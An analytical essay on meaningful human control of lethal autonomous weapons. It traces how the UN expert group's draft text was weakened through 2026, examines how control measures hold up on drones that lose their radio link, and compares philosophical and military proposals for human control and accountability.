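In its version of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the target's parameters. A weapon sent to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley would therefore be autonomous, although the Pentagon might class it as semi-autonomous.

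The draft prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also prohibits using one when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires. For weapons that pass these tests, states "should ensure" human judgement and control through five measures:

- The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations".
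- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They do this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself.
- The system cannot significantly change the mission's parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.
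- The weapon operates only inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Other provisions apply mainly before anyone uses the weapon. States should carry out legal reviews, test the weapon in realistic simulations, train its operators and commanders, provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

None of this requires a person to approve each attack. Human control comes mainly from the limits on area, time and targets, because they confine the weapon to what people decided beforehand. Article 36 made the same point about sensor-fused munitions in 2013.

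The draft's prohibitions are firm, but its control measures are only steps that states "should" adopt, and it gives no figures for any of the limits. A state could set a perimeter the size of a province and claim to have complied. Fixed figures would be hard to write, since a limit that suits a gun defending a ship from missiles would not suit a drone over a city. The draft could still have required states to set a figure for each mission and record their reasons, which would give investigators something to check.

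The provision on automation bias is weaker still, because it specifies no method and does not call on states to measure whether operators catch errors. The draft also does not require that operators have information from outside the system or the authority to refuse an attack, both of which a human failsafe needs.

### From the draft to the September report

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls the report a diplomatic breakthrough because states had agreed on a set of elements for the first time. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls it "significantly watered down" and lists the changes that weakened it.

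| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with the law | Kept |
| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Prohibited | Restrictions kept |
| Law that applies | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard required | Removed |
| Design and development | Rules must be taken into account at both stages | References removed |
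| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned in these terms | Added by July 2026, then removed |

By July, the text no longer limited targets to military objects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) interprets the December wording as limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and asks states to restore that limit. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on duration, area and number of engagements among the losses, which suggests they survived in some form.

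Removing design and development from the text may do the most damage to human control. Most decisions about how an autonomous weapon will behave come long before launch. The overly broad missile criteria behind the Tornado shootdown, for example, were a design choice. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, must still review new weapons under its Article 36. That review determines whether a weapon is lawful, but it does not require engineers to build in a timer or an understandable display.

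The narrower legal scope matters outside war because human rights law generally allows police to use force only as a last resort, and the ICRC worries that police will end up using armed forces' autonomous weapons. Cutting the reference to ethics removes the only basis for raising the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection that nobody decides to kill the particular person who dies.

Removing "predictable and reliable" may change less than it seems to. A commander who cannot predict how a weapon will behave cannot anticipate its effects, so the older prohibition arguably implies much the same requirement. But the July wording named specific qualities for testers to look for, and the ICRC valued it for turning the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practical requirements for how the weapon functions.

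The Washington Post later described how the changes came about, drawing on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) adds that American and Russian diplomats made intensive revisions in the final 15 hours. The Post also reported that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

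The December draft had no such explicit requirement. Its closest provision was the human assessment of legal obligations, which was meant to cover the effects of how the weapon selects and engages targets. If the deleted text meant that a person had to review every target before an attack, the weapons would no longer have been autonomous, and a state that wants autonomous weapons could be expected to resist that. It would be harder to justify deleting a requirement to review in advance the kinds of target a weapon could select.

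The definition also changed. The September report describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", where the December draft had required the combination to be "functionally integrated". The chair told delegates that the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together without being built for one another. A networked sensor might spot a vehicle, software elsewhere might classify it, and the nearest drone might attack. On a literal reading, the sensor and the software could each count as part of an autonomous weapon and need legal review.

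That could bring some targeting software under the Geneva text, but only where it feeds a weapon that can attack without a person. The text would still not cover Maven's recommendations for Minab, because people decided to strike.

The new definition also refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", whereas the December draft also covered weapons used only to destroy objects or cause injury. The practical difference is probably small, because the definition depends on what a system can do, and almost anything that can destroy a vehicle can kill the people inside.

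### A drone that loses its radio link

Pilots fly many of the small attack drones in Ukraine using a live video feed. A jammer near the target can cut the radio link just before the drone arrives, and flying low can also weaken the signal. Companies have responded with guidance modules such as the TFL-1, from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the software tracks it and steers the drone for the last stretch of the flight, even if the link fails.

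Such a drone is probably not an autonomous weapon under the December definition, because a person identified and selected the target and the machine only completed the attack. US policy treats it much like a homing missile. Sari (2026) notes that the US directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any choice it reserves for the operator.

But suppose the tank drives behind some trees and the software loses it, then picks up a different vehicle on the far side. No person selected that vehicle, so the drone has become an autonomous weapon mid-flight, or perhaps was one all along if capability is what matters. Whether the pilot's decision still controls the attack depends on whether the software stops when it loses a target or looks for another.

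Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area before diving on a target, and some may be able to search for targets from the start. The best-known example is the Turkish Kargu-2. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that forces in Libya had used it to "hunt down" retreating fighters without direct human control. Bode et al. (2023) caution that it is hard to verify whether the drone was in a fully autonomous mode. A wreck or a video of the strike may look the same whether a pilot or the software chose the target.

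Once the link is gone, the measures in the December draft hold up very unevenly:

| Measure | What it can do after the link fails |
|---|---|
| Chain of command and legal assessment | Nobody can revise the decision, though people still answer for it |
| Limits on types of target | Work only as well as the recognition software |
| Limit on time | Works if the drone carries its own timer |
| Limit on area | Works if the drone still knows where it is |
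| Limit on number of engagements | Works automatically if the drone destroys itself in its one attack |
| No change of mission by the system | Works if the software cannot choose a replacement target |
| Deactivation by a person | Fails |
| Self-deactivation | Works if jamming cannot disable the mechanism |
| Training and action against automation bias | Can help only before the pilot commits to the target |

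The draft lets states choose between deactivation by a person and a mechanism on board. Only the onboard mechanism is useful for this drone. A ministry could formally meet the requirement by installing a stop button, yet be unable to halt the attack once a jammer came on. A timer that disarms the warhead is closer to the railway air brake, because it works even when nobody has noticed a problem.

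Limits on area are more vulnerable to jamming than limits on time, because a drone can measure time with an onboard clock that needs no outside signal. Jammers often target satellite navigation as well as the control link, so a drone may be unable to detect that it has left its perimeter. It would need another way to find its position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images, or a rule to disarm when it can no longer determine its position reliably.

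Time limits also restrict the area a weapon can reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone flies at 20 metres a second. If it loses its link 25 seconds before impact, it can travel at most 500 metres, and a circle of that radius covers about 0.8 square kilometres. If it can search for 20 minutes instead, the radius is 24 kilometres and the circle covers about 1,810 square kilometres. The flying time is 48 times as long, but the area is about 2,300 times as large, because area grows with the square of distance.

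Suppose there is one civilian lorry in every 10 square kilometres that the software might mistake for a military one. On average, the drone with 25 seconds left has 0.08 such lorries within reach, while the drone with 20 minutes has 181. The second drone would not find them all, but its commander could not know much about them. A working perimeter enclosing four square kilometres would reduce the average to 0.4, even with 20 minutes of flight left. An armed force can therefore make up for a longer flight with a tighter perimeter, provided that the perimeter still works under jamming.

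None of these limits helps if the situation changes after the pilot commits to a target. Soldiers may climb out of a vehicle with their hands up, or a medic may run towards it. A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away, but without the link it will finish the attack unless the software can recognise surrender, which would be hard to do in a few seconds.

Armies lawfully fire artillery shells all the time, although a shell cannot turn away once fired. An autonomous weapon is comparable to a shell if it flies for only a few seconds towards a target that a person has just seen. The comparison gets weaker as the flight gets longer, because the person's information goes out of date. An Israeli officer, for example, remembered a house being bombed seven hours after the target was known to be at home. The comparison is also weaker if the weapon can choose a second target after missing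 the first, which a shell cannot do.

Stopping the attack also has drawbacks. If drones disarmed whenever they lost their link, a cheap jammer would protect any vehicle, and an army fighting for survival would be unlikely to accept that. A drone that falls short with live explosives may endanger whoever finds it. A reasonable rule would let the drone finish an attack on a target the pilot has marked, for a set number of seconds, and make it disarm if it loses sight of that target or runs out of time. This would satisfy the December draft's limit on changes of mission and keep the military advantage of the guidance module.

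### What each side wants, and why

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms and would largely leave controls to individual states, in line with humanitarian law. A state can write more detailed rules for its own weapons than 128 states could agree on, and update them faster. But every government would then judge its own compliance, and civilians under attack have no say in the attacker's policy.

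Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to the legal news service Jurist. The legal claim is partly right, because much of the December draft repeats existing duties, such as the ban on attacking civilians. But existing law does not specify a perimeter, a limit on the number of engagements or a self-deactivation mechanism, and these are the parts of the draft that would still work on a drone with no link to its operator.

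The treaty's supporters say that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Jurist reports that seven of them led the campaign for a binding protocol: Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Panama, Brazil and New Zealand. In October, a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under their proposal, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol by the end of that year.

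The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing law in two ways. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

The second proposal is to limit the weapons to targets that are military by nature. A tank will still be a military target when the weapon reaches it. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of ordinary passengers by the afternoon, and a weapon relying on the morning's information could kill them. The limit would also reduce how much the software has to judge. It would rule out some legitimate targets, such as a house that enemy troops have occupied, unless a person selected them.

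Neither addition would do much about a drone whose pilot has marked an individual soldier, because that drone probably falls outside the definition. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) focuses on weapons whose users may not know whom or what they will hit. In August, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target humans, The Brussels Times reported in *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

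Campaigners share most of these aims. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 member states in favour of negotiations in August. After the September session, Human Rights Watch put the figure at 70, a majority of the convention's members. Human Rights Watch criticised the September report but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. This was a gamble that states could strengthen the text later, and that the version left after the deletions would not become the strongest they could agree on.

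The best argument against expecting too much of a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a time limit or a target list is a software setting that an army can change overnight. The uncertainty about the Kargu-2 shows how hard it would be to prove a violation afterwards. Voluntary norms are just as hard to verify, though, and a treaty could at least require states to keep the logs that an investigator would need.

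### The Review Conference of November 2026

The states took up the report at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Observers include campaign groups, international organisations and states outside the convention (Acheson, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, 2026).

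*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the week. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The treaty's supporters then made concessions in stages. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by about two on Saturday morning it was an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".

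Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Both Løvold and Jurist blame the United States as well as Russia. The evidence is stronger against Russia, whose objections decided the outcome in the last few hours. The United States had helped to weaken the text earlier in the week, but it is unclear whether it would have blocked a negotiating mandate without Russia.

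The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. It will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, a decision the states put off until the drafting is finished. Since the group and the convention both work by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a binding outcome then too.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the result "an empty agreement". Under the consensus rule, the alternative may have been no mandate at all. But the expert group had already spent three years on a set of elements without deciding their legal status, and its new task looks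 much the same. Supporters of a treaty did gain evidence of wider backing. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though its earlier counts used a stricter test.

Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It could include both of the ICRC's additions and restore the references to design and reliability. Russia and the United States stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one, so it would not bind two of the armed forces that most need limits. It might still influence them through allies and suppliers that had joined.

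A government that wants the technical measures can require a timer, a fixed target lock and a self-deactivation mechanism in its next drone contract without waiting for either process. It can then test them with the radio link jammed before it accepts delivery.

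## Proposals for control beyond the final approval

A timer that disarms a drone is a form of human control because a person chose the time limit, even though nobody is in contact with the drone when it runs out. Several philosophers, engineers and military writers have built on this idea. Most accept that the person who gives final approval is often a poor failsafe, so they look for control in the decisions people make before and after that approval.

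To compare these proposals, suppose an army base near a town faces attacks by small explosive drones, and medical helicopters also use the base. The army buys a gun linked to a radar and cameras. A drone first seen two kilometres away, flying at 40 metres a second, will arrive in 50 seconds. If ten come at once, an operator who has to approve each shot gets five seconds per drone, so the army lets the gun fire at small uncrewed aircraft without approval.

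### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions that an autonomous system would have to meet to be under meaningful human control. The conditions are adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are morally responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Under this theory, people don't have to be exempt from cause and effect to be responsible, so they can remain responsible when a machine carries out part of the process.

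The tracking condition is that a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". It must also respond to the relevant facts around it. Engineers usually think of control as a causal link between a controller and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking is more about whether the machine's behaviour changes when its controllers' reasons change. An approaching medical helicopter gives the base commander a reason not to fire, so the gun should not fire. Somebody must also be able to demonstrate that it won't, and if no helicopter has ever come near the gun, the fact that it has never shot at one is not enough.

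The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" held by at least one person who designs or interacts with it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides this understanding into knowing what the system can do and appreciating one's own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The base commander might meet the condition by knowing that the cameras work badly in fog and accepting that leaving the gun on automatic in those conditions is their own decision.

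The gun could therefore meet both conditions without anyone pressing a button, and could fail both even if someone did. Suppose the army requires an operator to approve every shot, but the screen shows only a red symbol and a countdown. The software sometimes mistakes a slow helicopter for a drone, and nobody has told the operator. When this happens, the operator sees the same red symbol and approves the shot as usual, so the gun fires just as it would at a drone. The operator also doesn't understand the system well enough to satisfy tracing.

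Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not others that matter more morally. By the officers' account, Lavender's reviewers were in this position, since they could refuse a name but not raise the threshold.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves doubted that autonomous weapons could meet the tracking condition, because such weapons cannot reason as the law of war requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. The condition is much easier to meet for the base gun than it would be for a weapon searching for vehicles in a town, because few kinds of object fly towards the gun and the commander controls much of the airspace.

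### Turning the conditions into evidence

Neither condition gives a procurement official practical steps to follow. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws on work in defence, automated driving and healthcare to propose nine principles. Two are tracking and tracing themselves, and most of the others concern sources of control beyond the operator. An organisation should identify the people close to the machine, such as its crew, and those further away, such as designers, trainers and regulators, and map how they affect one another. It should involve the people with a stake in the system and divide the work clearly between human and machine. It should also evaluate the system during both design and use, and change the software or the training when it finds a fault.

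Calvert adds redundancy, meaning a backup for when something fails, to the earlier theory. This is useful, but Calvert counts the user as one possible backup, and the Patriot crews were supposed to fill that role. Calvert also expects users to gain control as they gain experience. That may be true of someone who often has to act, but Bainbridge's argument suggests the opposite for someone who mostly watches a reliable machine and may learn from experience to stop checking it.

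The framework identifies who could influence a system, but does not measure whether they do. Calvert writes that methods for assessing control are still under development and that tracking is especially hard to capture in a general diagram. An army could fill in every box and still not know whether its gun would shoot down a helicopter. For the base, it would need to attach some evidence to each decision:

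| Stage | Who decides what | Evidence that control exists |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defence officials decide what the gun may attack and when it must hold fire, and engineers write the software | A document linking each reason for holding fire to behaviour that testers can check |
| Testing | Testers independent of the supplier decide whether the gun passes | Matched trials in which only the morally important fact changes |
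| Mission limits | The base commander sets the sector, the hours and the conditions for automatic fire | A dated record of the settings and the reasons for them, and proof that the commander can predict what the gun will do |
| Engagement | The software picks individual drones, and the crew decides when to stop the gun | Times from unannounced drills, measured from the first sign of trouble until the gun stops |
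| Review | An officer outside the crew's chain of command examines every firing and can suspend automatic mode | Dated changes to settings, software or training after the officer finds a fault |

In a matched trial, testers might fly a drone towards the base and then send a helicopter along the same path with its transponder off. If the gun holds fire in all 300 helicopter trials, they can be about 95% confident that it would fire wrongly less than 1% of the time in those conditions. With one helicopter flight a day, a 1% error rate would still mean three or four wrong firings a year. The commander should therefore not rely on the gun to recognise helicopters. Switching off automatic fire along their route would be better, because it protects them even when the software is wrong.

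It is cheaper to test whether the commander understands the gun. An examiner could play recordings of 20 approaching aircraft, some in fog or with faulty transponders, and ask the commander each time whether the gun would fire. A commander who is often wrong should not be allowed to switch the gun to automatic, even with a training certificate.

### Rules that vary with the weapon and the setting

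The base gun works in an unusually simple setting, so a rule that suits it may be dangerous elsewhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who identified the three human roles described earlier, propose "if–then" rules rather than a single level of control for all weapons. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

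| Level | Division of work | When the rules would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | As an agreed exception, such as a planned strike on a known target |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it | As an agreed exception, only for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
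| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not allowed, unless limits on time and area are so tight that the choice of target is really the operator's |

Some features are reasons to control a weapon more strictly, including the ability to learn, work in a swarm or loiter. The Israeli Harpy NG, for example, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and in that time a mobile radar may move next to a school.

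The base gun would probably qualify for level 4, because it attacks uncrewed drones and the crew can stop it. If the army later wanted it to fire at people approaching the fence, the exception would no longer apply. Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces can accept this kind of distinction. One version searched for targets by itself within an area an operator chose. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

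Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's plan, states would have to agree on each exception, and any weapon they had not agreed on would stay at the two strictest levels. A single objector, who can block any rule in Geneva, could therefore keep a strict one in place. This is clever drafting, but it gives military powers a good reason not to sign.

The scale is also weak because it ranks systems by who acts, with little regard for whether that person can catch a mistake. The attack on the school in Minab probably took place at level 2, one of the safest on the list. Amoroso and Tamburrini call for understandable information and training at every level, but without evidence that these work, a level 2 system with an out-of-date database could be more dangerous than a level 4 gun covering an empty field.

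### Should control move to the design stage?

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues that last-minute human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because time is short, information is poor and people are under stress. He says people should make the main decisions when they design the system. Operators should then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as attacks that drift away from the expected pattern, and not intervene in individual decisions.

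In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a white van to a threat, and soldiers see one. They can judge it only by cues such as its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that engineers can put those cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

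Somebody also has to decide how to weigh the risk of attacking an innocent van against the risk of letting an armed one through. Suppose an army considers the first mistake nine times as bad as the second. Firing then does less expected harm than holding fire only if the van is more than 90% likely to be armed. Santoro is right that a frightened soldier should not have to invent this number at a checkpoint. Officials should also settle it openly because, as Kozlovski points out, the relevant reasons do not always favour one course of action. If they leave such a case undecided, the outcome will depend on whatever default a programmer chose.

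The threshold cannot stay fixed, however. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack on an armed van may still kill bystanders if the van has stopped beside a bus queue. Engineers could raise the threshold when cameras detect people nearby, but they cannot know months in advance how much military advantage destroying this particular van will bring. It may be heading for a crowded field hospital, or it may have just delivered its last load. A person who knows the current battle has to make that judgement, although they could make it for several similar attacks at once. For the base gun, the commander can make it before switching to automatic, because each drone poses much the same threat and the debris falls on empty ground.

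Santoro expects the objection that no designer can foresee every situation, and replies that a situation too new for a well-trained model will probably also be too new for one person under pressure. That is a fair answer if the only choice is to guess at once, but people can often wait, ask someone or look for another kind of evidence, as Petrov did when he drew on what he knew of American strategy. Engineers can build a machine that stops in unfamiliar situations, but it has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, which Patriot's software did not do with the Tornado.

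Monitoring for systemic failure can also miss rare errors. If a system attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, there is only about a 10% chance that it will make even one such error in the first 100, so the monitors may see nothing wrong for months. They would be more useful against a sudden change, such as a lowered threshold that adds thousands of names to a target list. Their attention would also tend to decline during long, dull watches, a problem Mackworth measured in the 1940s, though Santoro wants software to help them.

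The argument is strongest when the reviewer has, in Santoro's words, "no more information than the system itself possesses". In most planned strikes, the reviewer could have more. Designing Maven more carefully would not have corrected the old database entry for the school in Minab, so someone still had to check that target against newer evidence. Moving targets pose the opposite problem, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, because if control ends with the planning, a state still owes civilians a duty of care but can no longer influence what happens to them.

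### Control for what, and how much?

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022) doubts that anyone can say where human control belongs without first saying what it is for. The paper mentions safety, responsibility and dignity as common reasons for wanting it. If the aim is safety, a person belongs wherever tests show that having one reduces harm, which for some fast systems may be far from the decision to fire. On the invented base, dignity is not at stake when the gun shoots at drones, and the commander can answer for the decision to switch it on. If the gun shot at people at the fence, the same arrangement might be just as accurate but still objectionable.

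Davidovic would not necessarily object even then. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between choosing one enemy soldier on good evidence and defining a group of targets on equally good evidence, and thinks any difference depends on which works better. This comparison relies on the evidence staying equally good. Someone watching a particular soldier may see him drop his weapon, while a system applying a definition written that morning can take surrender into account only if the definition includes it and the sensors can recognise it. Those who agree with Robert Sparrow that somebody must decide on each death will also not accept accuracy as sufficient.

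Davidovic warns that testing can remove a safeguard. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when the operators wrongly reject good recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. Davidovic imagines operators who hesitate whenever a legitimate target appears next to something that looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove the distracting information, the operators become more accurate, and the system passes. But one day the object may really be a school bus, and the operators will no longer have the cue that would have made them stop.

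Designers can still improve confusing displays, but they could test each change on cases where the machine is wrong as well as cases where it is right. If, to take invented figures, a new screen raises acceptance of correct recommendations from 80% to 95% but cuts the share of errors that operators catch from 60% to 20%, the operator has become a worse failsafe. Davidovic's later comment, *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), calls for a careful classification of the ways people can exert control, so that policies can specify the kind intended.

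Wood (2026) objects that some versions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". Requiring a person to directly control each attack would prohibit any weapon from operating autonomously, including existing missile defences that few people object to. Wood would let people exercise control by setting the rules a weapon follows, which the philosopher Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", even if nobody takes part in the "firing loop".

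Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out at night when civilian machines are unlikely to be working, and require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. In Wood's terms, the weapon then extends its user's will. Software that recommends targets may instead weaken its users' control, because people who defer to it stop using their own judgement while formally making every decision. Wood therefore thinks an unsupervised weapon can be under firmer human control than a strike that an officer approves on a computer's recommendation. The Minab and Lavender cases make this quite plausible.

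The complaint about a disguised ban is less fair to campaigners such as Human Rights Watch, who openly call for a ban. It applies better to people who say they would permit autonomous weapons but set a condition that no such weapon could meet.

Wood also thinks tracking demands too much. A thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit is under its owner's control even though it cannot respond to the owner's reasons, such as a visitor with an illness who needs a warmer room. The law does not require a grenade to respond to reasons either. The best reply is that a "system" in this theory, as Kozlovski explains, includes people and procedures as well as equipment, so a thermostat and a considerate host can respond to a visitor's illness together. A weapon that flies alone for nine hours has nobody to respond in this way, so its users have to keep it away from places where new reasons are likely to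 arise. In practice, this leads to much the same limits as Wood recommends.

Disagreement remains over what control is supposed to achieve. Wood writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the weapon but is using it negligently. That may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it does not protect the people the bullets could hit. It is also hard to reconcile with Wood's own requirement that users be able to foresee what a weapon will do. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, which outside evidence and review are meant to test.

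### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the word "control" altogether. It starts from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper proposes treating machines similarly. Constant control is hard to maintain when an enemy is jamming the radio, and it wastes the speed that makes autonomy useful.

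One example is a fictional robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision partway through, and the soldier reaches surgery.

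Few people would want the vehicle to wait by the tree while the soldier bled. But the story is reassuring because the machine is carrying a casualty and relaxes its limits only enough to allow a small delay. An armed vehicle that lost contact and relaxed a limit on where it could fire would be far more dangerous. The December 2025 draft in Geneva would have prevented a weapon from making significant changes to its mission without human intervention. A commander could follow that rule and still benefit from delegation by deciding beforehand which limits the machine may relax. For example, the evacuation vehicle could take longer if it lost contact, but the base gun could never widen its sector.

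The analogy with a human subordinate is also incomplete, as Hepworth and colleagues partly admit. They accept that mutual trust between commander and machine is impossible, and they list shared understanding, orders, intent and initiative as only partly applicable to machines. They also write that the machine's actions may not always be predictable, and they propose shaping its decisions through constraints and preferences. That is not enough for a weapon, because a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot judge whether an attack is lawful.

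Much of the dispute is about how to define meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which is narrower than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing. A commander who understands a machine, sets firm limits and can show that it respects them would meet those conditions without watching it. The two proposals differ more clearly on responsibility, which Hepworth and colleagues would secure through the norms and discipline of the whole military unit. Units can learn from mistakes and change their procedures, but a court cannot try a unit's culture for a war crime.

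### The moral crumple zone

Spreading control across many people makes it harder to say who is to blame when something goes wrong, and the easiest person to blame is whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened.

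The Navy's decision to charge the captain of the USS John S. McCain, despite the flaws in the ship's steering system, partly fits the pattern of a crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for a system's failure. Armed forces do not always blame operators. They punished nobody for shooting down the Tornado or Iran Air 655, but the designers of Patriot's software and the Vincennes's displays did not have to answer publicly for their decisions either. A system's design can go unexamined whether the operator is blamed or nobody is.

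Tracing should prevent organisations from assigning responsibility arbitrarily. Kozlovski discusses the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a human test driver was on board. Naming the test driver or an engineer as responsible would not be enough to satisfy tracing. The organisation would also have to give that person suitable training and make it technically possible for them to act on their responsibility. An operator who has five seconds and a red symbol to go on is not in that position, so blaming the operator would not satisfy tracing either.

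An organisation could still abuse the tracing condition. It requires only that at least one person understands the system and their responsibility for it, and the cheapest person to train is usually the operator. An army could send its gun crew on a two-day course about the software's faults, have them sign a form accepting responsibility, and claim that every shot was traceable. If the crew then failed to stop the gun in time, the army could blame them more easily because of the form, though the helicopter would be no safer.

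To prevent this, the army would have to decide before deployment who could realistically stop each kind of failure. If the gun shot down a helicopter because nobody had tested it against a broken transponder, the testers and the officials who accepted their report should answer for that. If the commander had left automatic fire on along the helicopter's route, the commander should answer for it. The crew should answer only if they had a clear warning, enough time and a stop button that worked. Even then, investigators should ask why the helicopter's safety had come to depend on the crew pressing a button.

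## Designing people and machines to check each other

Machines can also check people, so that the helicopter's safety does not depend on a crew pressing a button in time. Collaborative intelligence means designing people and machines as a joint system in which each does what it does better and checks the other. The idea is attractive because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. The Vincennes crew misread a climbing aircraft that Aegis had measured correctly. Petrov doubted a false alarm that had passed every earlier check.

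Suppose, with invented numbers, that a targeting cell makes 100 errors. Fifty are data errors, such as a mistyped grid reference, and fifty are context errors, such as failing to question why a supposed barracks has a playground. A person catches 30% of the data errors and 70% of the context errors, while a program catches 90% of the data errors and 10% of the context errors. The table is based on the assumptions that two checkers work independently on each kind of error and that the cell corrects any error either of them catches.

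| Who checks | Data errors caught | Context errors caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| One program | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Two people | 25.5 | 45.5 | 71 |
| Two programs | 49.5 | 9.5 | 59 |
| A person and a program | 46.5 | 36.5 | 83 |
| The same pair, after the person relaxes | 46.5 | 18.5 | 65 |

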